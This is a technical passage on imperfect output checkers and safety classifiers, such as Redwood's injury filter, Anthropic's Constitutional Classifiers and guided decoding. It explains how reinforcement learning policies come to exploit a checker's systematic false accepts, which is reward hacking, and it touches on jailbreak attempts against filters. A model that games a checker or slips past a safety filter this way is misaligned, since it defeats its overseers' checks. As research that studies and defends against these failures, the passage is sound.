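Suppose half the complaints ask for a refund, and 36% of the replies to those complaints promise a refund, compared with 4% of the replies to the rest. Then 20% of all replies violate the constraint, as in the running example. A checker that looks only at the complaint, and gives replies to refund requests a lower score, has an AUROC of 0.75. If it rejects every reply to a refund request and accepts the rest, its FAR is 10%, its FRR is 40% and its J is 0.50. But it gives all 16 replies to the same complaint the same score, so it can't help choose among them.

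*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, each with a stored reference score. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the study picked the highest-scoring response for each prompt. Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. After the study subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

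GPT-5 chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Its recovery, the improvement over a random choice divided by the improvement from perfect choices, was only 21%. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference), so the overall correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had good responses. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied.

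Easy comparisons made the judge look even better. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, though the judge was no better at separating similar responses. A validation set full of blatant refund promises would make a checker look better in the same way.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. Recalibrating the scores improved the overall correlation but had almost no effect on recovery, because it didn't change the order of the responses.

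These responses came from several generators or system prompts, while best-of-n usually draws all its candidates from one. Landesberg tested the single-generator case on only 24 prompts, where the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. GRPO also depends on differences within a group, so the same weakness would probably make its rewards less useful, though the study didn't train a generator. Developers can test for this weakness by having people label several replies to each complaint, then counting how often the checker scores a reply that satisfies the constraint above a reply to the same complaint that violates it.

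## Using the checker as a filter

The simplest filter is rejection sampling, which generates replies to the same prompt one at a time and sends the first one the checker accepts. Its output follows a simple formula, which shows how many violations will get through.

### What sampling until acceptance produces

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator answers prompt x with reply y. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts that reply and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the share of the generator's replies to x that the checker accepts. The system sends y on draw k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 draws, the generator then writes y, and the checker accepts it. Adding up these probabilities for every k gives

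P(system sends y) = p(y|x)·c(x, y)·[1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = p(y|x)·c(x, y)/A.

This is the earlier formula for a perfect filter, with the checker's verdict in place of the true label. The system therefore samples from the generator's distribution conditioned on the checker accepting the text, not on the text satisfying the constraint.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows that keeping only the outputs that satisfy a yes-or-no constraint gives the distribution closest to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, among those that always satisfy the constraint. Rejection sampling therefore guarantees only that the checker accepts every output, and it changes the generator's distribution no more than that requires.

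If a share v of the generator's replies violate the constraint, the share of violations among accepted replies is

v·FAR / [v·FAR + (1 − v)(1 − FRR)].

The table applies this to the running example's checker, with an FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5%.

| Generator's violation rate | Replies accepted | Draws per output | Violations among accepted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.3% | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
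| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 27.0% | 3.7 | 29.6% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0 | 100% |

The checker is the same in every row and divides the odds of a violation by (1 − FRR)/FAR, here 9.5, so the result depends on the starting odds. Raising the violation rate from 20% to 80% makes those odds 16 times as high. To keep the share of violations at 2.6% even when the violation rate is 80%, the FAR would have to be 16 times lower, about 0.6%.

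The last row matters even for a good generator, because it may always give a violating reply to a few prompts. On such a prompt, the system rejects about nine replies and sends the tenth, which is a false accept. Limiting the number of draws reduces this risk. If the system stops after three draws and passes the complaint to an employee, it sends a violation on such a prompt 27% of the time. On a prompt with a violation rate of 20%, it runs out of draws only about 1% of the time.

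The overall figure of 2.6% is also too low because violation rates differ between prompts. Suppose again that 36% of replies to refund requests and 4% of replies to other complaints violate the constraint. After filtering, 5.6% of replies to refund requests and 0.4% of replies to other complaints still violate it. Since the system answers every complaint once, the average is 3.0%.

### Redwood's story filter

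In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how rare a filter could make failures. People labelled the data because language models weren't yet reliable enough to do it. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on fan fiction, was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. No one was supposed to get injured in the new sentence.

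A sentence broke the written rule if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted as injuries.

Only 2.4% of the generator's ordinary sentences broke the rule, so the team looked for prompts that were likely to produce injuries. For example, they searched for "sliced" near a word like "sword" but away from words like "bread". With these prompts, injuries rose to 10% of the 166,210 training examples. The team then repeated injurious examples up to five times during training and counted every "Unsure" label as an injury.

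The checker was DeBERTa, an encoder with 304 million parameters. It estimated the probability of an injury, and the filter rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.002. If the scores were calibrated, this threshold would be right when a false accept did about 500 times as much harm as a false reject. To choose it, the team asked people to compare pairs of the generator's sentences and used the results to estimate how often filtered text would beat unfiltered text. They took the strictest threshold at which filtered text would win at least 48% of comparisons, allowing for sampling error, where equal quality would give 50%.

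On 100,033 new examples, the checker passed 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences (0.08%), though with so few errors the true rate could be as high as about 0.26%. It also rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences. Even so, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.3% of the time, with a margin of 0.7 points, so filtering caused no measurable loss of quality.

Such a high FRR did little damage because a story can continue in many harmless ways. Ziegler and colleagues caution that other tasks may not allow such strict thresholds. If the 25% of good replies that a refund checker rejects include every explanation of the refund policy, customers who ask about it will get evasive answers.

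The filter also needed more draws than expected from its overall rejection rate. It rejected about a quarter of random sentences, which would mean an average of 1.3 draws per output. But it rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences that the generator proposed during rejection sampling, so the average was 2 to 2.5. The rate was higher during sampling because most proposals come from difficult prompts. A fight scene may need dozens of draws, while a quiet conversation needs one.

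The team estimated failures after filtering by weighting examples to account for difficult prompts. They generated 100 alternative sentences for each prompt and weighted its accepted examples by one over the share of those sentences that the checker accepted. They estimated 3 injuries per 100,000 outputs with the filter, compared with about 2,400 without it. The 95% interval was 0 to 7 per 100,000, which the team considers too narrow because a single missed failure on a very difficult prompt could count for as much as 100 failures on easy ones.

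The team then retrained the checker in three rounds on about 18,900 hard examples, which came from attempts to write descriptions of injuries that the checker would accept. These replaced an equal number of ordinary examples. People with a tool that suggested word changes now needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13, and people without it needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The failures also seemed less severe, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten texts per checker.

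Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The final checker again passed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, and its estimated failure rate of 2.2 per 100,000 is well within the error of the earlier estimate. Retraining did make failures harder to find, though they still existed, and some of this gain may have come from the checker learning to recognise the style of the hard examples.

### Constitutional Classifiers

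Redwood's project relied on more than 100 human labellers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead had language models write the training data for its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" lists permitted and restricted kinds of content, and Anthropic turns it into training data in five steps.

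1. The developers write the categories. "Explaining high-school chemistry" is permitted, for example, and "acquiring restricted chemicals" is not.
2. A model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
4. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the texts.
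5. The developers add ordinary harmless questions and answers, then fine-tune the classifiers.

In this procedure, each text effectively gets its label from the instruction used to generate it. This makes examples easy to produce, and changing the policy requires only a new constitution and another round of generation and training. But a text that strays from its instruction will have the wrong label, and violations written on request may be more blatant than real ones. The permitted categories help by showing the classifier harmless texts on similar subjects.

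An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then expanded the permitted categories and the training data and reset the thresholds, which cut refusals to about 1.74%. A version covering only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version blocked over 95% of a held-out set of attempts to get forbidden information, while Claude without the classifiers blocked 14%.

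The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's input and another that saw only Claude's output. But as with the refund rule, the same answer can be harmless after one question and harmful after another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a single classifier that reads the input and output together. This took 50% more compute than the old design, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute to screen everything and pass only what it flags to the stronger one.

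In such a cascade, the system rejects a text only if both classifiers do. Suppose the first classifier has an FAR of 2% and an FRR of 30%, and the second, stronger classifier has an FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5%. If their errors are independent, the combined FRR is 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%, and the combined FAR is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%. The first classifier can therefore flag many harmless texts, but no later step can catch a violation that it misses.

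In Anthropic's cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the stronger classifier, and the total running cost fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient version of the stronger classifier accounts for a factor of about 3, so the cascade itself saved a little under half of the remaining cost. The cheap classifier then made up 77% of the total. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run because it only computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces internally as it writes. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then combined the scores from the probe and the classifier.

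| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found, and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 |
| One classifier for input and output together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Linear probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

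Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute, and this saving is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The evidence that the new system has fewer serious failures is weaker still. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one could be luck.

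The refusal rate limits how much harmless traffic the filter can block, but it doesn't show the FAR or what share of refusals are correct. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real violation and the filter caught them all, only 1 of its 50 refusals per 100,000 exchanges would be correct.

### Guiding the generator before the text is complete

A system that streams text to the user can't wait to check the finished text. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier therefore scores, after every token, how likely the finished text is to be harmful, and stops the model if the score is too high. A similar prediction can steer the generator towards text that the checker will accept.

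Let E(s) be the expected probability that a text beginning with s will satisfy the constraint once it is complete:

E(s) = Σ P(continuation | s) · f(s + continuation),

where the sum covers every possible continuation and f is the checker's score for the full text. The system multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next token by E for the text including that token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a reply begins "We'll make sure you", and the next word is "get" with probability 0.6 or "know" with probability 0.4. If E is 0.3 after "get" and 0.9 after "know", the products are 0.18 and 0.36, so the new probabilities are one third and two thirds.

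With exact values of E and a yes-or-no checker, this gives the same distribution as rejection sampling. Each step multiplies a token's probability by the new E divided by the old one. Over a whole text, the product of these ratios reduces to the final verdict divided by the starting E, which is c(x, y)/A. Guidance therefore needs fewer draws than rejection sampling, but its output contains the same share of violations. A generator that violates the constraint 80% of the time would still violate it 29.6% of the time when guided by the running example's checker.

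Nobody can compute E exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, the sum has about 10⁹⁴ terms. Sampling can estimate E, but scoring 20 continuations for each of 50 candidate tokens requires 1,000 continuations per token written, and the estimate is still poor for rare outcomes.

Another option is to train a classifier to predict the outcome from a partial text, as Sharma's team did. But steering and stopping need different predictions. If half the texts that share a harmless opening turn harmful later, E after that opening is 0.5. That value is right for steering, but stopping every text with that opening would block the half that stay harmless. Cunningham's team therefore gave more weight in the probe's training loss to tokens where the probe predicted harm, so that it could treat an opening as harmless until something harmful appeared.

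*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) makes the sum manageable by simplifying both models. When looking ahead, it replaces the generator with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model that moves between a fixed set of hidden states and chooses each word based only on its current state. It replaces the checker with a classifier that gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together.

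The calculation then works backwards from the end of the text. Let m(z) be the average weight of the words that state z produces, and let Bₜ(z) be the expected product of all the weights after position t if the model is in state z at that point. At the end of the text B is 1, and before that

Bₜ(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) · m(z′) · Bₜ₊₁(z′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states z′. Suppose one state covers explaining policy, with an average weight of 1, and another covers offering money, with an average weight of 0.6. From "explaining", the model stays there 90% of the time, and from "offering" it moves to either state half the time. With one word left, B is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 for "explaining" and 0.8 for "offering". With two words left, B for "explaining" is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.91.

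The system computes these values once and reuses them for every text. To get E, it averages B over the states the model is likely to be in, then multiplies by the weights of the words already written.

TRACE raised generation time by only about 10%, and training a classifier for a new constraint took seconds. In a toxicity test, GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. Without guidance, at least one continuation was toxic for 25.4% of prompts, and TRACE reduced this to 2.6%. With GeDi and FUDGE, two earlier methods that train neural classifiers to judge partial texts, the figures were 21.7% and 37.1%. Accurately predicting the rest of the text seems to have mattered more here than having a sophisticated classifier.

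Toxicity suits this approach because individual words often indicate it. The refund constraint is much harder because no fixed weight for "refund" can be right in both "I can promise a refund" and "I can't promise a refund", so TRACE would probably make the generator avoid mentioning refunds.

Ahmed and colleagues keep the neural checker and approximate its behaviour around one example instead. Their method, SConE, takes each likely next token and has a small auxiliary model fill in the rest of the text. The checker scores this sample s once. The system also computes the gradient of the score, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. It then estimates

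E ≈ f(s) + gradient · (average embedding of similar texts − embedding of s).

The average is easy to compute because SConE treats the words of similar texts as independent, given the sample around them. SConE's weak point is assuming that the score changes linearly with the embedding. Changing "can" to "can't" may barely move the embedding, but it reverses the correct verdict.

Llama 3.2 1B generated ten continuations for each of 400 prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 37.3% of prompts with ordinary sampling, 2.8% with best-of-n selection and 0.3% with SConE. SConE's advantage over best-of-n was larger when the target was rare. In a test of steering towards toxic text from harmless prompts, best-of-n succeeded on 37% of prompts and SConE on 88%.

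However, the classifier that steered the generator also scored the results, and Ahmed's team treats that score as ground truth. The experiment therefore shows that SConE produces text the checker accepts. If the checker passes a certain kind of violation, steering towards acceptance makes such violations more common, and they count as successes in the reported score. Detecting this would require a separate reference judge.

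### Training the generator to avoid close calls

Guidance leaves the generator's weights alone. Developers can also train the generator to suit the filter, and the obvious reward is the probability of passing. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this tends to produce text just on the passing side of the threshold, where the checker makes the most mistakes. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, first appeared in October 2025. It uses the reward

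R = u + |f − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model and 0.5 is the filter's threshold. A reply with an f of 0.55 gets only 0.05 from the second term, while one with an f of 0.95 gets 0.45.

As f rises, passing a text becomes more valuable and rejecting it becomes less valuable. At the best threshold, the two are equally valuable. The system passes texts above the threshold, so a higher f helps there, and rejects texts below it, so a lower f helps there. The value is therefore lowest for a text at the threshold. The two directions are not necessarily equally good, since a clear violation leaves the customer without a reply. The argument also assumes that the generator stays fixed, but training can change how often texts with a given score are really violations.

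Ball and Haupt trained four generators with GRPO on 7,880 prompts, a mix of ordinary instructions, harmful questions and attempts to bypass safety training. The filter was Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier. GPT-4.1 then rated the outputs that passed, and rejected outputs counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful. The table gives harmfulness scores, with the change in helpfulness in brackets. Helpfulness before training was between 2.1 and 2.8.

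| Generator | Before training | Full reward | Without u | Direction set by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 (+0.13) | 0.01 (−0.73) | 0.27 (−0.25) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 (+0.03) | 0.03 (+0.03) | 0.29 (−0.24) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 (+0.03) | 0.01 (+0.04) | 0.16 (−0.22) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 (−0.05) | 0.05 (+0.04) | 0.27 (−0.25) |

The full reward made every generator less harmful and changed the helpfulness of the three larger ones little. It also moved scores away from the threshold, as intended. On attempts to bypass safety training, the share of the smallest generator's outputs with an f below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%. But these comparisons are with untrained generators. Compared with training on u alone, the results were mixed, so it is unclear how much the boundary term adds to the helpfulness reward.

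Without u, the smallest generator learned to refuse almost everything, because refusing is an easy way to get a confident "safe" score. The filter's quality also mattered. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B without u against ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller safety classifier, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

This reward also rewards confident violations. A reply with an f of 0.05 gets the same 0.45 as one with an f of 0.95, on the assumption that the filter will easily catch it. The last column of the table shows a test of that assumption, in which the reward encouraged clearly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts and clearly safe answers to the rest. The filtered output became more harmful for three of the four generators and less helpful for all four. The generators refused less often and wrote more explicit violations, and the filter didn't catch them all.

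The standard version avoided this outcome in the experiments, but Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could increase any kind of harm on which the classifier is confidently wrong. If a refund checker gives "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket" an f of 0.99, that reply gets 0.49 of a possible 0.50 from the boundary term, and the generator learns to write it more often.

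## Using the checker as a reward when it makes mistakes

When the checker's verdict is the reward, the policy may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. If the checker in the running example accepts a random 10% of violating replies, the policy can't learn to write more of the accepted ones, because nothing sets them apart from the rest. But if the accepted 10% all contain "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket", the policy can learn to write that phrase. A single error that the policy can learn to trigger may therefore ruin training, even though training can tolerate high rates of random error.

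### Random errors shrink the signal

Let c be 1 if a text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it violates it, and let the reward be 1 if the checker accepts the text and 0 otherwise. If the checker's errors depend only on c, the formula for the observed pass rate applies here too, with c in place of the true rate:

expected reward = FAR + J·c.

Every text earns the FAR regardless of quality, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean, leaving the term J·c. In the running example, satisfying replies therefore earn 0.85 more than violating ones on average, instead of the 1 more they would earn with a perfect checker. The reward still favors satisfying replies as long as J is positive.

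Rad and colleagues turned this into an equation for the course of training. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so in a large group the average advantage of satisfying texts exceeds that of violating ones by J/σ. If v is the share of the policy's outputs that violate the constraint and η is the learning rate, then

dv/dt = −η · (J/σ) · v²(1 − v)².

While the policy writes both kinds of text, everything on the right except J is positive, so violations die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no trend if it is zero. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the final result. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Training can't start if v is 1, because the policy has to produce some satisfying text before the reward can make it more common.

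To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changed the verdicts of the programs' tests. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | FAR | FRR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
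| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped when J was positive, had almost no effect when it was zero, and destroyed the policy's ability when it was slightly negative. The runs ended after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still less accurate than the clean ones, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

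At a J of 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects, but this may depend on the base rate. Suppose all problems are equally hard and the policy solves 13% of them. In groups of eight outputs, as in the experiment, the average advantage of correct programs would then exceed that of incorrect ones by 0.75 if the checker made only false rejects, and by 0.60 if it made only false accepts. If the policy solved 80%, the gap would be 0.61 with only false rejects and 0.73 with only false accepts. Random false rejects could therefore slow learning more than false accepts when the policy usually satisfies a constraint.

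### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of error rates. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, using the true test results. An answer without a properly marked block of code scored −0.25.

To add noise, they made two random decisions for each group of 16 answers to the same problem: whether to count all the group's passed tests as failed, with a probability equal to the FRR, and whether to count all its failed tests as passed, with a probability equal to the FAR. The table shows the five combinations in which the FRR and FAR were equal, next to a separate experiment that reversed all of a group's test results together and repeated each setting three or four times. Both columns give the best score reached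 during training, which averaged 0.900 without noise.

| Both error rates | J | Grid | Separate experiment, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.888 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.781 | 0.599 |

The last row seems to contradict the threshold at zero, because the policy scored only 0.487 before training. With both rates at 50%, a quarter of the groups keep their true results, a quarter have them reversed, and in the other half every answer gets the same result, so on average the tests don't show which program is better. But the noise never changed the −0.25 penalty, so the policy could still learn to produce a block of code. Before training, its answers often ran out of space, so learning to finish them could raise the score a lot without making the policy better at programming.

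The grid also used one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Some of its cells suggest that they vary by a few points. Swapping the two error rates in this design leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged, so mirrored cells should differ only by chance. The score was 0.860 with an FRR of 50% and an FAR of 15%, and 0.886 with the rates reversed. The grid therefore can't show which kind of error is worse. The 0.781 is the average of two records with the same seed, and the four repeated runs at 50% in the separate experiment had a standard deviation of 0.11.

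Noise that affects whole groups also probably does less harm than a checker's errors would. Reversing every result in 10% of the groups trains the model wrongly on those groups but correctly on the other 90%. A checker judges each text separately, so its errors can change the ranking within any group. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of 10% of individual answers, the best score fell to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, though only two runs used individual reversals.

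Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect rewards and found that the amount of error training can tolerate also depends on the model being trained. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The reward's J was 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that training will work, even when the errors are random.

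### Errors that the policy can cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random checker errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, where code can check every answer exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker.

In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with the word and still mostly did the arithmetic, but it stopped improving early because it was already getting full reward. In another run the word was "python", and the policy learned to write a program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker. The two flaws are equally simple, but the policy can say "Certainly" and still solve the problem, whereas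 writing a program and making up its output replaced the arithmetic.

Collapse could happen even when the FAR started very low, because the policy raises the FAR by writing more of what the checker wrongly accepts. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the FAR rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Systematic false rejects were much less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using the format and then learned almost normally.

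Not every persistent false accept leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes injected errors from natural ones, which are already present in a test suite that developers use and recur on the same tasks. Gupta and Joshi cover one study in which natural errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The damage depends on how often the policy initially produces the flawed pattern and how much extra reward it gets for it.

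### How a rare exploit takes over

An example shows how these two factors interact. Suppose the policy produces three types of output, and each type's share grows in proportion to exp(reward × T), where T is the amount of training. Rad and colleagues derive this growth for a policy that maximises average reward at each step, with a KL penalty for moving away from its previous version. GRPO's speed differs, so T doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps.

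At the start, 20% of outputs are good, and the checker accepts them 95% of the time. Another 79.9% are ordinary violations, which it accepts 10% of the time, and the last 0.1% are exploits, which are violations it always accepts. The FAR is 10.1% and J is 0.85, so on a random sample this checker would look almost identical to the one in the running example.

At T = 10, the three types have relative weights of

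- good: 0.2 × e^9.5 = 2,672
- ordinary violations: 0.799 × e^1 = 2.2
- exploits: 0.001 × e^10 = 22.

Dividing by their sum gives the shares in the table.

| T | Good | Ordinary violations | Exploits | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.271 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.950 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.953 | −0.05 |
| 106 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.975 | −0.05 |
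| 200 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 1.000 | −0.05 |

Training works almost perfectly at first, but continued training reverses the gains. The average reward still never falls, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the reward across outputs, which can't be negative. A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise quickly to 0.95 and then slowly and steadily to 1.

The threshold is still J = 0 at every moment, but J now changes during training. As ordinary violations disappear, exploits make up more of the violations that remain, and the FAR rises. J reaches zero at T = 10.6, when 99.1% of outputs are good and fewer than 1% are exploits. From then on, the average violation gets a higher reward than the average good output, so the share of good outputs falls. An estimate of J from before training can't be used to predict this reversal.

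Exploits become as common as good outputs when exp(0.05 × T) equals 200, the initial ratio of good outputs to exploits, so T = ln(200)/0.05 = 106. Making exploits ten times rarer would raise T only to 152, because T depends on the logarithm of the initial ratio. Reducing the FRR from 5% to 1% would raise it to 530. In this model, exploits gain on good outputs only because the checker rejects some good outputs. Without these false rejects, both types would earn the same reward and the ratio would stay at 200 to 1. However, the policy can easily learn to avoid false rejects that follow a pattern.

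The example also assumes that every type of output appears in training in its exact proportion. If each update uses 512 outputs, as in VerIF, an exploit that makes up 0.1% of outputs appears about once every two updates. An exploit that makes up one in a million outputs would appear about once every 2,000 updates, so it might never appear in a short training run.

### What a KL penalty does

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, here with weight b. The best policy under this penalty gives each output the probability

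starting probability × exp(reward / b),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula from the example with T = 1/b, so the penalty stops the process at that point. With b = 0.1 training ends at T = 10, where 99% of outputs are good, and with b = 0.005 it ends at T = 200, where 99% are exploits. Any b between 0.02 and 0.2 keeps at least 94% of outputs good. But a developer can't work out this range in advance without knowing how common the exploits are and how much more reward they earn.

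A strong penalty also limits how much training can improve the outputs when the checker is noisy. Suppose there are no exploits, 20% of outputs are good at the start and b is 0.1. The odds of a good output end at 0.25 × exp(J/0.1). With a J of 0.85, 99.9% of outputs end up good, but with a J of 0.10 only 40% do. Under a fixed penalty, random errors therefore lower the final share of good outputs as well as slowing training. Neither the experiments of Rad and colleagues nor the injected-noise experiments on Python problems used a KL penalty, so they don't test this effect.

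*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that if training starts from the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence can't exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by the penalty's strength, b. The probability of an exploit can't change by more than the square root of half that divergence. In the three-type example, the acceptance rate starts at 0.27, so it can rise by at most 0.73. To guarantee that exploits gain no more than 10 percentage points, the divergence must be at most 0.02, which requires a b of about 36. With a penalty that strong, the share of good outputs would rise only from 20% to 20.4%.

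The guarantee is this weak because the penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not whether it moves towards good outputs or towards outputs that exploit the checker. If the starting policy already exploits the checker often, a policy that stays close to it will too.

### When exploits grow without a higher reward

In the three-type example, exploits displace good outputs because the checker accepts exploits more often. Moya and colleagues show that exploits can also become more common when they earn the same reward as good outputs. Their analysis assumes that the checker never rejects a good output, so every output is good, an exploit, or rejected. The same model weights produce all three types, so an update that makes one type more likely also affects the others.

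Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise the log-probability of satisfying outputs, exploits and rejected outputs fastest. Let h be the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. Training on the checker's reward moves the weights in the direction

(1 − h)·s_C + h·s_E − s_R = (s_C − s_R) + h·(s_E − s_C).

Exploits gain on satisfying outputs if this movement has a positive component along s_E − s_C. The exploited share therefore grows exactly when

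(s_E − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + h·|s_E − s_C|² > 0.

The product on the left measures whether moving from rejected to satisfying outputs also favours exploits. Suppose the checker rejects blunt promises of money, and the policy learns to write in a softer, more reassuring tone. The product is positive if "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket" fits that tone better than a plain refusal does. If the policy instead learns to avoid all promises, the product is negative. The other term is never negative, and it grows with h because exploits that are already common contribute more to each update.

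The team tested the condition in a simulation where it could calculate every probability exactly. The product was −1 and |s_E − s_C|² was 4 at the start, so the exploits' share of accepted outputs should grow when it is above a quarter. When exploits began at 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. When they began at 50%, correctness fell throughout. When they began at 30%, correctness rose at first, because a growing acceptance rate can outweigh a growing share of exploits, and then fell.

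The condition applies only to the current policy, since all the quantities in it change during training. It is also hard to use directly, because calculating s_E requires knowing which accepted outputs are exploits.

### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot find the exploits in the training record without further information about what is correct, even though the record contains every prompt, output, verdict and weight update.

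Two hypothetical training runs have the same prompts, starting policy, checker and random choices. Every accepted output satisfies the constraint in the first run, but some accepted outputs in the second are exploits. Training never uses the true labels, so both runs produce the same outputs, verdicts and updates at every step, and their records are identical. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off equally often in both runs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

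Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help to identify them. For any division of the accepted outputs into satisfying ones and exploits, the opposite division fits the record equally well. A program that labels an accepted output from the record alone will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two divisions. Such a program also can't guarantee fewer exploits without losing satisfying outputs, because an update that removes exploits under one division removes satisfying outputs under the other. A KL penalty has the same limits, since it uses only the policy and its starting point.

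Exploits can still be detected despite the proof. Anyone who knows what a refund promise is can read "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket" and rule out the division in which it is satisfying. But that knowledge has to come from outside the record, and collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't supply it.

### Correcting the policy with audited labels

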